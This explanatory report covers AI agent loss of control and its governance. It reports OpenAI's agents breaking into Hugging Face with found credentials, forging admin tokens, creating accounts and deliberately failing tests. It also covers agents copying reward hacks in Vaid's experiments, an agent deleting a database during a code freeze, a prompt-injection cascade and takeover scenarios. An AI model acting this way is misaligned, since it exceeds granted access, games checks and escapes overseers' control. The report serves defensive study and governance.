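1. What is the larger accident, and what steps would lead to it?
2. Did this incident complete a step that the accident needs?
3. Which barriers remained, and would each have acted in time?
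4. What could make those barriers fail together, such as a shared key, model, policy or person?

Nobody has the data to apply a one-in-a-million threshold to agents. The National Academy of Engineering mentions a simpler rule that needs no probabilities, under which an event is a precursor if one safety system failed completely or at least two failed partly. A company could apply this rule to any incident for which the answer to question 2 is yes. It should also record serious incidents that fit no known sequence, in case its list of accidents is incomplete.

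Suppose the larger accident is a big theft through false bills. If the invoice agent pays an honest supplier twice, the wholesaler may be without £5,000 for a week, but the mistake isn't a step towards such a theft. Paying a forged £40 bill that both checks missed is a precursor, even though the loss is trivial, because only the thief's choice of amount kept it small.

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a precursor to the spread of malicious code through public software, because the last barrier was the outside maintainer who rejected the agent's code.

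The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database was a precursor to permanent data loss, because the code freeze failed completely and the rollback was the only safeguard left. The deletion is much weaker evidence about loss of control in the AI safety sense, because nothing prevented Lemkin from regaining control.

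## How could ordinary loss of control lead to something larger?

Four routes could lead from ordinary loss of control to loss of control in the AI safety sense. Agents and credentials that nobody owns could let a misaligned system work unnoticed. Agents could copy one another's bad behaviour or share access. A failure could spread from one organisation to the next until nobody can stop it. And companies could become so dependent on agents that switching them off is no longer practical. The first steps of each route have already happened but the last steps haven't, so most of the disagreement is about the steps in between.

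### Unowned access as cover

Suppose a capable, misaligned AI system gets into the wholesaler's network and finds the key to "inv-recon-2", the service account that the administrator was afraid to delete. If the system acts through that account, anyone who reads the logs will see a familiar name doing roughly what it has always done. The route has five steps:

1. An organisation has agents, accounts or keys that nobody looks after. *Observed in many companies.*
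2. A capable agent obtains some of this access and uses it outside its task. *Partly observed.* OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with credentials they had found on the internet, but those credentials had owners, who had merely exposed them.
3. People don't notice, or they take the activity for normal use. *Observed, for days or weeks at a time.*
4. The agent sets up access or copies of itself that survive a determined search. *Not observed.* OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts, but staff removed them once they looked.
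5. The agent uses this position to do harm that people can't stop. *Not observed.*

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems already have enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control, or could get them without help, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger, and people would have to keep preventing the trigger indefinitely. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

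Orphaned credentials contribute to this state because they still work after everyone has forgotten them. Nobody has weighed the benefit of leaving that access in place against the risk, as somebody at least does when a company decides to let an agent approve payments.

The best objection is that the most dangerous systems are in AI laboratories. A laboratory has the newest models, the computers to run thousands of copies, and control over how the next model is trained. The wholesaler's agent has none of these. It relies on exchanging text with a model provider, which can cut it off, and it has no copy of the model to take elsewhere. Tidying up all the wholesaler's old accounts would therefore do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

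This objection is probably right about where a rogue deployment would start, which is why METR looked for one inside four AI companies. But the deployment could then spread to other companies. OpenAI's agents started in a laboratory and ended up on another company's servers, and one of the two models involved was already on sale to the public. As at the wholesaler, nobody at the laboratory was counting the accounts and keys that its agents left behind. Ordinary companies therefore matter less as the source of a dangerous system than as places where it could get access, money or computing power.

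A provider also can't cut off an agent that runs on a downloaded model. *We're flying blind on agents* (Chace, 2026) describes what different groups can use to count agents. AI developers see the traffic to their own models, cloud companies see the agents that customers register on their platforms, and analyst firms mostly rely on surveys and vendors' accounts. None of them can see an agent that a company runs on its own machines with a downloadable model. Reid and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which agents that an organisation thinks it has shut down persist as a "shadow population", using resources and taking actions that outsiders would still trace to that organisation. They add that an agent would need a very capable model to keep itself going like this, so a company can lower the risk by using a weaker model where one is good enough, as is probably the case for matching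 invoices.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A single agent that breaks a rule may do little harm, but agents increasingly read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also copy each other's cheating.

Vaid counts 20,111 agents across the 17 experiments, but this includes an agent again for each round it works, so the number of separate agents was probably nearer 12,000. At least four-fifths of the 20,111 ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it broke the ban on fitting code to the tests, usually by making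 its code return the wrong answer the test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted code that cheated and rejected honest attempts.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
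| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But in the experiments on labels, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label in the record, so the labels did affect how many agents copied it. Agents may have treated "accepted" as permission. They may also have copied the cheat because it showed them a method that worked, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

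In the first round, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A company could easily write something similar by accident, such as "invoices that match the order go straight to payment".

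Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30 per cent within a few rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid didn't randomly assign cheating neighbours to agents.

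Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed it as accepted. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so a company can't rely on the brand.

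It is hard to say how far these results carry over to companies. Every agent in the experiments faced a problem that it couldn't pass honestly, and all the work was programming. Suppose n agents see each cheat, a share f of them have a task where the same cheat would work, and a share c of those copy it. Each cheat then leads, on average, to this many more:

n × f × c

Cheating spreads if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With six readers who all have the same flawed task and a copying rate of 34 per cent, the result is about 2, so cheating spreads even though a reviewer rejects it. If only one task in 20 has the flaw, the result is about 0.3 even with a copying rate of 94 per cent. At those same rates, the result rises to 4.7 if 100 agents read the same record. The model is crude because it ignores agents that see several cheats, but it suggests that the danger depends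 heavily on how many agents share a record and how often their tasks are impossible.

Agents can pass on access as well as methods, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared credentials on their message board, but Vaid didn't test this. The steps from a single cheat to something larger would be:

1. An agent breaks a rule and an automatic check accepts the result. *Observed in experiments.*
2. Other agents copy it or use access it has shared. *Observed in experiments and at OpenAI.*
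3. The behaviour carries over to different work. *Mixed evidence.* Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over from written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. None of the network agents cheated on their second problem.
4. It spreads through a company's ordinary agents faster than staff can correct it. *Not observed.*
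5. The agents together resist attempts to stop them. *Not observed, beyond some attempts to hide activity in OpenAI's tests.*

One can object that an agent that copies a cheat hasn't acquired a new aim. Vaid's agents copied a way to get past a test they couldn't pass honestly, and the network agents followed the rules again as soon as they had a different problem. A company could end up with a lot of bad code this way without its agents becoming any harder to switch off.

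The objection seems right about most of Vaid's results but less so about OpenAI's incident. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) recounts that messages persuaded some agents to fail the test deliberately so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Copying a useful trick doesn't explain why those agents gave up the score that their own task rewarded. However, OpenAI had trained them to work together, so it is uncertain whether ordinary office agents would do the same.

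### Failures that cross company boundaries

A company can stop a failure among its own agents if it finds out in time. It has less power to do so when other organisations' agents are involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example at the wholesaler | What the wholesaler can do |
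|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Its invoice agent passes bills to its own payment agent | Change or stop either agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an agreement | Its purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents in a marketplace | Stop its own agent and ask the marketplace to act |
| Open environments | No central authority | Its agent uses a public tool or answers an unknown agent | Stop its own agent and distrust the rest |

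The wholesaler may not know which tier it is in. It built the invoice agent to write to people at its suppliers. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer its email, the wholesaler's agent will be negotiating invoices with another company's agent, even though the wholesaler has changed nothing.

In an invented cascade, an attacker tampers with a public currency-conversion tool so that its replies contain a hidden instruction to forward bank details. The wholesaler's agent follows the instruction and copies it into an email. A supplier's agent reads the email and does the same. Each company sees one odd message in its own logs. The tool's operator can take it down, but this does nothing about the instructions already sitting in hundreds of mailboxes. The route looks like this:

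1. An error or attack reaches something that many organisations use. *Observed, as when thieves took the tokens that Drift held for its customers.*
2. Agents in those organisations act on it. *Observed in security tests and, according to Reid and colleagues, in some real incidents.*
3. They pass it on to agents elsewhere. *Researchers have shown how this could work, but there is no well-documented large case.* On Moltbook, a social network for agents, one study counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts.
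4. No organisation has the power to stop it everywhere. *This gap already exists, but no large cascade has tested it.*
5. Services that people depend on fail together and stay down. *Not observed.*

Stock exchanges can partly address the fourth step by suspending trading automatically when prices move too fast. Reid and colleagues explain that this is harder for agents because the halt would have to work across many platforms at once, and nobody has brought their operators together to arrange it. It is also unclear whether an operator that stopped everyone else's business would have legal protection.

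If many companies use the same model, the same failure can occur at each of them without spreading from one to another. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Scaling sameness*, from Gradient Institute, where Reid and his co-authors work, points out that a shared error can look like agreement. If the wholesaler's agent and the supplier's agent misread a discount clause in the same way, each will seem to confirm that the other is right.

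So far, though, the boundaries between organisations have limited failures more than they have spread them. Salesloft, for example, was able to end much of the Drift theft centrally. Companies also tend to give agents that deal with outsiders narrow jobs, such as extracting information from forms, with strict limits on what they can do. People can usually repair the damage from a cascade, even when it is expensive, so most cascades would not count as loss of control under the narrow definition. Reid and colleagues present their discussion of agents that shape open environments as an exploration of what could happen, not a forecast.

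The objection is convincing for now, but it depends on companies remaining cautious about what they let their agents do with outsiders, and on somebody noticing a cascade early. Chace argues that nobody has an overall view of which agent failures are spreading, so the first signs might look like unrelated minor faults at different companies.

### Agents that nobody can afford to switch off

A company could lose control by becoming dependent on its agents, even if it knew about all of them and could switch each one off. Suppose the wholesaler replaces its accounts staff with agents. Three years later, nobody can reconcile invoices by hand, and the old procedures no longer fit the software. The finance director can switch the agents off at any time, but the company would miss its payments within a week.

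Four accounts describe how something like this could happen to a whole society. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the fact that machine learning is better at goals that are easy to measure. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and a system that can try many strategies will widen the gap. In his scenario, people correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex for anyone to judge, and that job also goes to automated systems that pursue measurable targets.

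In the second part of Christiano's scenario, training also produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Society becomes so automated that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes some systems to fail, which creates conditions that others were not trained for, so they fail too.

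In an AXRP (2021) podcast interview, Christiano argued that people couldn't simply reverse course after handing work to billions of AI workers, because almost everyone and everything that gets things done in the world would oppose the reversal and could prevent it.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) tells a similar story in which no system has to seek influence. Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends profitable decisions, and those that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their remaining workers and, because banks are too slow, move to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with little to follow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people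 or only keep them satisfied. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Production eventually uses up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

Critch argues mainly that competition drives the process, whichever company takes each step. If a regulator restrains one company, another takes its place. In one version of the story, governments could shut down the web only by fighting both the companies and the people who rely on them.

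*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to pay for labour. If AI does most of the work, this second reason weakens. A state that gets its money from taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to care what its citizens want.

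Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may still be rich, but their influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems can pay more. The paper also describes how expecting automation can speed it up. If employers think software will soon do the accounts, they stop training bookkeepers, and after a few years they need the software because there are too few bookkeepers.

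Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one overwhelming event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it passes a critical threshold. In her main scenario, these harms include manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Her account gives ordinary agent failures the most direct role, because each one could weaken society a little more. It is also hard to test, since nobody knows how much damage would bring society close to the threshold.

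The common steps in these accounts are:

1. Companies give agents work that people used to do. *Observed.*
2. They lose the staff, skills and procedures they would need to take it back. *Probably happening in places.*
3. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. *Predicted, but not yet shown.*
4. Switching the agents off would do more harm than leaving them on. *Observed on a small scale with older software, which administrators leave alone for fear of breaking something.*
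5. People can no longer change what their institutions do. *Not observed.*

The strongest criticism comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or influence tend to organise, and voters and governments react, yet in these scenarios society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

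This isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Christiano expects popular campaigns for reform, but thinks states that slow down will fall behind. Both explain why resistance might fail, but neither shows that it would. Jedlička's own view isn't very reassuring either, because he expects that conflict over AI could cause great disruption, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

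A separate problem with the production web is that competition explains why companies would automate, but not why the result would harm their owners, unless the agents are also misaligned. A company whose agents reliably served its shareholders could automate just as much and compete just as well. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that people who own no shares could lose their influence even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

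Better records of agents would do little about any of this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the response has to come later, in how society integrates AI and ensures people can meet their needs. A company can keep enough skilled staff to run without its agents for a while, but if its competitors don't do the same, it pays for a precaution that mostly benefits others.

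### Is ordinary security enough?

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, leaving time to adapt, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can control AI systems with existing methods, such as least privilege, monitoring, audits and fail-safes, without first solving the alignment problem. They would treat an agent that exceeds its access mainly as a security problem, not as an early form of a machine takeover.

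Many security specialists reached a similar conclusion after the Hugging Face attack. According to Kahn, they advise companies to treat agents like employees who might turn against them, by strictly limiting their access and monitoring the network in real time. Kahn thinks this makes more sense than relying on an agent's chain of thought, because companies guard against dishonest staff without reading their minds.

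The 2026 incidents give this view considerable support. General network monitoring caught the agents at the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared server with a shared credential, which ordinary security practice would have ruled out. But the view also depends on organisations using these methods. OpenAI had skilled security staff and every reason to be careful, and it still restarted its tests two days after finding that someone had taken over the server. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this calls for better rules and enforcement, not a different theory of AI. Their argument would be weaker if a well-run company had used all the normal methods and its agents had still got past them, but none of these cases shows that.

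Others think the ordinary problem is the one that matters. Edwards urges businesses to govern their agents because of security risks and rising costs (*Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl*, 2026). Davenport blames large groups of agents and wants governments to outlaw them (*It's the Agents, Stupid!*, 2026). Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks people can properly follow perhaps fewer than ten. OpenAI's case fits this argument, but a limit on numbers wouldn't have helped Jason Lemkin, who lost his database to a single agent while he was watching it.

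The opposite worry is that attention to sprawl distracts from misalignment. A company can complete a register of its agents, report progress to its board and feel safer without learning anything about what a capable model would do if it could escape correction. Boards may also prefer to focus on sprawl because it is easier to quantify.

The two concerns hardly compete at the wholesaler, which can't do alignment research and has good reason to cancel old keys. Limiting access also helps against both careless and misaligned agents. The conflict is more serious inside an AI laboratory, where the same few people may have to choose between cleaning up accounts and studying why a model broke its instructions.

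### Do visible failures make a catastrophe less likely?

If small failures are visible and embarrassing, companies may fix their causes before anything worse happens. By this argument, the Hugging Face attack made the world safer, because it did limited damage and frightened the people who could prevent the next one. AI developers' actions after the attack are a partial test of this argument.

Some evidence supports the argument. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed. Kahn reports that Anthropic then paused high-risk evaluations and some of its reinforcement learning. It added software to stop models that try to leave a test environment, strengthened its sandboxes and set stricter requirements for outside testers. It also called for a lawful and verifiable way for laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI expanded its monitoring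 and tightened its rule for serious alerts.

Less encouragingly, OpenAI made these changes only after its agents had harmed another company, even though its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The disclosure also didn't immediately make others more careful. Four days later, agents at the UK AI Security Institute began exceeding the limits of a test.

OpenAI also didn't stop using very large groups of agents. Davenport notes that it set about 10,000 of them to work on a mathematical problem within about two months of the attack. A mathematical problem is much safer than a hacking test, and OpenAI may have supervised these agents better. But it did not conclude from what happened in July that such groups are too large to manage.

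Companies can learn only from the events they can reconstruct, and Kahn reports that OpenAI had not kept about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. OpenAI's improved monitoring depends on reading agents' reasoning, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped to investigate the attack, warns that future agents may not reason in ordinary language, in which case a fix that works on today's models could fail without anyone noticing.

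Almost all this evidence comes from AI developers and a government testing body. Wholesalers and hospitals also read about the Hugging Face attack, but there is no similar record of what they changed. They may have concluded that it concerned only companies that run hacking tests.

Christiano raises a deeper problem with the argument, which is that people who become good at stopping small failures early may get no medium-sized warnings, and the next failure they see could be one they can't recover from. He doesn't suggest leaving small failures alone, but it matters what people repair. OpenAI fixed one fault when it rebuilt a server in early July. Its later rule for pausing activity after a serious alert should also apply to failures very different from the one in July, as long as something still raises the alert.

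## How can an organisation keep track of its agents and stop them?

To keep control of its agents, an organisation has to find them, assign each one an owner, limit their access, monitor them, be able to stop them, and eventually retire them. The order matters because an organisation can't assign an owner to an agent it hasn't found. Suppose a larger group buys the wholesaler. The group's security team believes its companies run several hundred agents but has no list of them.

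### Finding the agents

The team can look in four places, and each has blind spots.

| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Agents with their own account or token in a company system | Agents that use an employee's login | Working out which accounts belong to agents |
| Network traffic | Programs that contact a model provider from the company's network | Agents on outside servers, and models that run on the same machine | Monitoring tools, and staff objections to them |
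| Bills | Paid accounts with model providers and cloud companies | Free accounts, personal cards, and agents bundled with other software | Little, but one bill may cover dozens of agents |
| Asking staff | Home-made agents and what they are for | Agents whose builders have left or fear getting into trouble | Staff time |

The invoice agent has a service account, so it would appear in the identity records, but somebody would have to guess what it does from the name "inv-recon-2". Its traffic wouldn't show up on the company's network because it runs on a rented server. It would appear in the bills only if the analyst had charged the server to the company, and asking staff would have worked only until the analyst left.

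With two lists, the team can also estimate how many agents it has missed. Suppose 300 agents appear in the identity records, 200 appear in the bills, and 120 appear in both, making 380 different agents. The bills cover 120 of the 300 agents in the identity records, or 40 per cent. If they also cover 40 per cent of all agents, the total is about 500. Subtracting the 380 already found leaves about 120 agents in neither list.

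The general formula is:

estimated total = (agents in list A × agents in list B) / agents in both lists

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

The formula assumes that being in one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to be in the other. This is doubtful, because the same thing can keep an agent out of both lists, which makes the estimate too low. For example, an agent that an employee runs on a free account with her own login appears in neither the bills nor the identity records. If the group has 150 agents like that as well as the 500, the two lists don't change and the formula still gives 500, although the true total is 650.

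Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. The same agent may be called "inv-recon-2" in one list and "finance server 7" in the other. If the team recognises only 100 of the 120 matches, the estimate rises to 600.

The team can test the estimate of 500 agents by asking a random sample of departments which agents they run. If the estimate is right, the two lists cover 380 of the 500, so about 38 of every 50 agents that staff mention should already be listed. If only 25 of every 50 are, the lists cover about half of all agents, and the total is nearer 760. This check still misses agents that nobody remembers.

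A company can also find unknown agents by blocking any that aren't registered, which gives their owners a strong reason to come forward. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted register, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Blocking all unregistered agents at once could stop work that the company depends on, so it is safer to log them for a month or two first and announce the date when blocking will start.

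### An owner, a purpose and an expiry date

A useful register records who answers for an agent and when its permission ends. The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named person in accounts, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices with purchase orders and query differences |
| Permissions | Read the supplier mailbox and purchase orders; approve invoices under £2,000; write only to known suppliers |
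| Expiry date | 30 June, unless the owner renews it |
| How to stop it | The accounts, tokens, schedules and helper agents to switch off |

An agent's owner should be a person. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a committee, function or job title isn't enough, because somebody has to be able to explain a decision afterwards. A department's name also stays in the register after everyone who understood the agent has left.

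Writing down the purpose may show that the job doesn't need an agent. Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether a fixed sequence of steps would be enough, with a language model used only where necessary. The wholesaler could match most invoices with an ordinary script and send only the unusual ones to a model.

An expiry date stops an orphaned agent even if nobody notices that its owner has gone. The firm in the earlier example, which gained six orphaned agents a month, ended up with 120. If every agent expired once a year, with the dates spread evenly, an orphan would last six months on average, and the firm would have about 36 at any time. This assumes that only a real owner can renew an agent.

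Reviewing 500 agents twice a year, for 20 minutes each time, takes about 333 hours a year. If the team reviews only the riskiest quarter this way and spends five minutes a year on each of the others, the total falls to about 115 hours.

When renewal fails, it is usually because owners renew everything without looking. Long registration forms cause the problem Oswal and Cadeddu describe, in which staff avoid registering their agents at all. A company can reduce this avoidance by making registration the quickest way to get a working key, and by not punishing people who report agents they built without permission.

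### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Each agent needs its own identity, so that the organisation can see what it did and cut it off without stopping anything else. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity even for each running copy of an agent, because otherwise investigators can't tell identical copies apart.

An agent's credentials should expire quickly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, points out that an ordinary key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can use it. The post recommends tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one service. An existing method can also tie a token to a secret held by the rightful program, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

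Oswal and Cadeddu's system goes further by checking where an agent is running and under which account, then issuing it a credential that expires within minutes. Staff can cut the agent off by not issuing new credentials. The drawback is that every agent needs an additional piece of software alongside it.

Short-lived credentials don't limit how long an agent keeps its access if they can be renewed automatically and indefinitely, as with the invoice agent's refresh token. The right to renew also needs an expiry date, ideally the date listed in the register.

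Narrow permissions still matter while a credential is valid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise granting extra access only when an important action requires it, and withdrawing it straight afterwards. The invoice agent, for example, shouldn't be able to approve a £50,000 bill with the same credential it uses for a £50 one.

### Checking each action as it happens

Several proposals from 2026 would put a checkpoint between agents and the systems they act on, an approach called run-time governance. Before the invoice agent could send a message to a supplier, a separate program would check it against the company's rules, then allow it, block it or ask a person.

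Kaptein and colleagues want this program to run outside the agent. Instructions in a prompt make a bad action less likely but can't prevent it. Checks inside the agent's software are also weak, because an agent that can write code might write some to bypass them. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that restrictions can push agents into workarounds nobody anticipated, as happened after OpenAI rebuilt its package server.

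Oswal and Cadeddu divide the work into five parts: finding agents, proving their identity, deciding on each action, keeping a record that outsiders can verify, and checking what each agent is made of. Their system blocks any action that nobody has defined and reports it to an operator. It keeps one log entry for each type of action, because a blocked agent may retry thousands of times and would otherwise fill the log.

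A checkpoint slows every action, and if it fails, no agent can act. A company could let agents continue unchecked during a fault, but an attacker would then have a reason to cause one. Oswal and Cadeddu are running four of their five parts in private pilots, but neither their paper nor Kaptein and colleagues' shows how much harm such a checkpoint prevents.

The company also needs logs that agents can't change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest using several independent monitors, but the monitors help only if they don't share a model or a key.

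### Reviewers who approve without reading

Human approval works badly as a control when people have to approve too much. NIST compares this with a known attack in which criminals send somebody login requests until the person taps "allow". Users can get into the same habit when an agent keeps asking for permission.

Suppose a reviewer at the wholesaler receives 400 requests in a seven-hour day, which leaves about a minute for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 105 of them. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, they advise slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people see mainly the actions that are costly or hard to undo.

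They also suggest testing reviewers with deliberate errors. The wholesaler could add 20 false bills to the queue and block payment on them. If the reviewer catches 12, the measured detection rate is 60 per cent, though with so few bills the true rate could be from about 40 to 80 per cent. The test is still more informative than the number of approvals, which can look the same whether or not anyone reads the bills.

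NIST mentions another option, in which a person approves an agent's whole plan in advance. That person gets fewer approval requests and can see how the steps fit together. But an agent's next step depends on what it has just read, so the plan may need to change partway through, and the person would then have to approve the changes.

### Why ending the process is not enough

If the group decides to stop the invoice agent and an administrator ends its program on the rented server, the agent may still have effects in four ways.

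- **Live tokens.** Its key and tokens still work, so anyone with a copy can use them.
- **Scheduled restarts.** The server starts the program again at seven the next morning.
- **Child agents.** A helper that it started keeps writing to suppliers.
- **Dependent work.** Friday's payment run includes the invoices it has already approved.

Most of these problems appear in OpenAI's account of its July incident. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Four days later, they stole the key that the package server used to sign its tokens and used it to forge an administrator's token. Cancelling every known token isn't enough after that, because whoever has the key can make more. On 19 July, responders had to block new test runs as well as stop the existing ones. More than seven hours after they began stopping runs, they deleted an administrator account that an agent had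 created that day.

Files that agents leave behind can also mislead other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called the AI Village, where one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Stopping the agent that invented the list wouldn't have removed the file.

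It is usually best to cut off the agent's access first, then disable its schedules, stop the agent and its helpers, and hold any unfinished work. If staff end the program first, it may restart with a working key. However, cutting access first may stop the agent halfway through a task, so somebody has to check what it left incomplete.

Reid and colleagues recommend designing agents so that a shutdown signal passes from an agent to every helper it started, and giving each helper a time limit in case the signal fails. Oswal and Cadeddu's checkpoint reads an off switch before every action, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action rather than when a token expires. They add that operators will hesitate to use a slow switch.

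### What a stop drill should measure

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want organisations to test it under independent observation or admit that they haven't. A drill for the invoice agent could measure the following:

| Measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Time from alert to decision | The only person who can decide is on holiday |
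| Time from decision to the agent's last action | The accounts system records an approval 40 minutes later |
| Credentials that still work | A tester logs in with a copy of the old key |
| Restarts and surviving helpers | The agent runs again the next morning |
| Dependent work still moving | Disputed invoices stay in the payment run |
| Damage to other systems | The payroll stops because it shares the key |
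| Time to resume the work by hand | Staff need three days to find the old procedure |

A company can use these timings to find the delay that causes the most harm. Suppose an agent sends ten wrong messages a minute. An alert reaches staff after 30 minutes, they take another 30 to decide what to do, and the mail service accepts the agent's last access token for another hour. By then the agent has sent 1,200 messages. An off switch that worked immediately would halve that to 600. To reduce it further, the company would have to notice or decide sooner.

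A drill on a live system may disrupt real work, but practising on a test copy may miss forgotten keys and schedules that exist only in the live system. One compromise is to drill on a copy first, then on the live agent at a quiet time. Companies also tend to announce drills and hold them when experts are present, so the results reflect the best case. An occasional weekend drill would be more realistic.

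### OpenAI's new rules for incidents

OpenAI's changes after July mainly address how long it takes staff to notice worrying activity and decide whether to pause it. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag such activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

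The company is writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It has also promised rules on who decides about restarts, isolating systems and notifying those affected.

These are sensible changes, but several were still in development when OpenAI described them in August, and the company published no results from drills. Even if everything works, up to an hour could pass between a flag and a pause. That would have been a great improvement in July, but it would have been far too slow to stop the three-minute theft at Cloudflare. Only narrower access or an automatic block can prevent a loss that fast.

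### Retiring an agent

Retiring an agent takes the same steps as stopping one, but the company also has to make sure that nothing still needs it. The administrator who is afraid to delete "inv-recon-2" could disable it for an hour, with somebody from accounts watching, and then for a day. If nothing breaks, he leaves it disabled through at least one month-end before deleting it. An account used only for the annual tax return would need a longer wait.

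Attempts to log in with the disabled key during this period show that a copy of the agent or some other program is still trying to use it. The company should keep the logs and the register entry in case somebody later asks who approved a payment. It should also record who now does the agent's work, or an employee may build a new agent to do it.

### What the official guidance recommends

Official guidance from 2026 is consistent on the basics but differs on how much agents should be allowed to do. The strictest comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until security practices and standards mature, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An invoice agent that can approve payments probably goes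 beyond what this advice allows.

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government is more permissive. It offers a range of controls for each kind of failure and lets organisations choose among them based on the possible harm and the cost. This makes the report more useful to a company that already runs agents in sensitive work, but also easier to use selectively.

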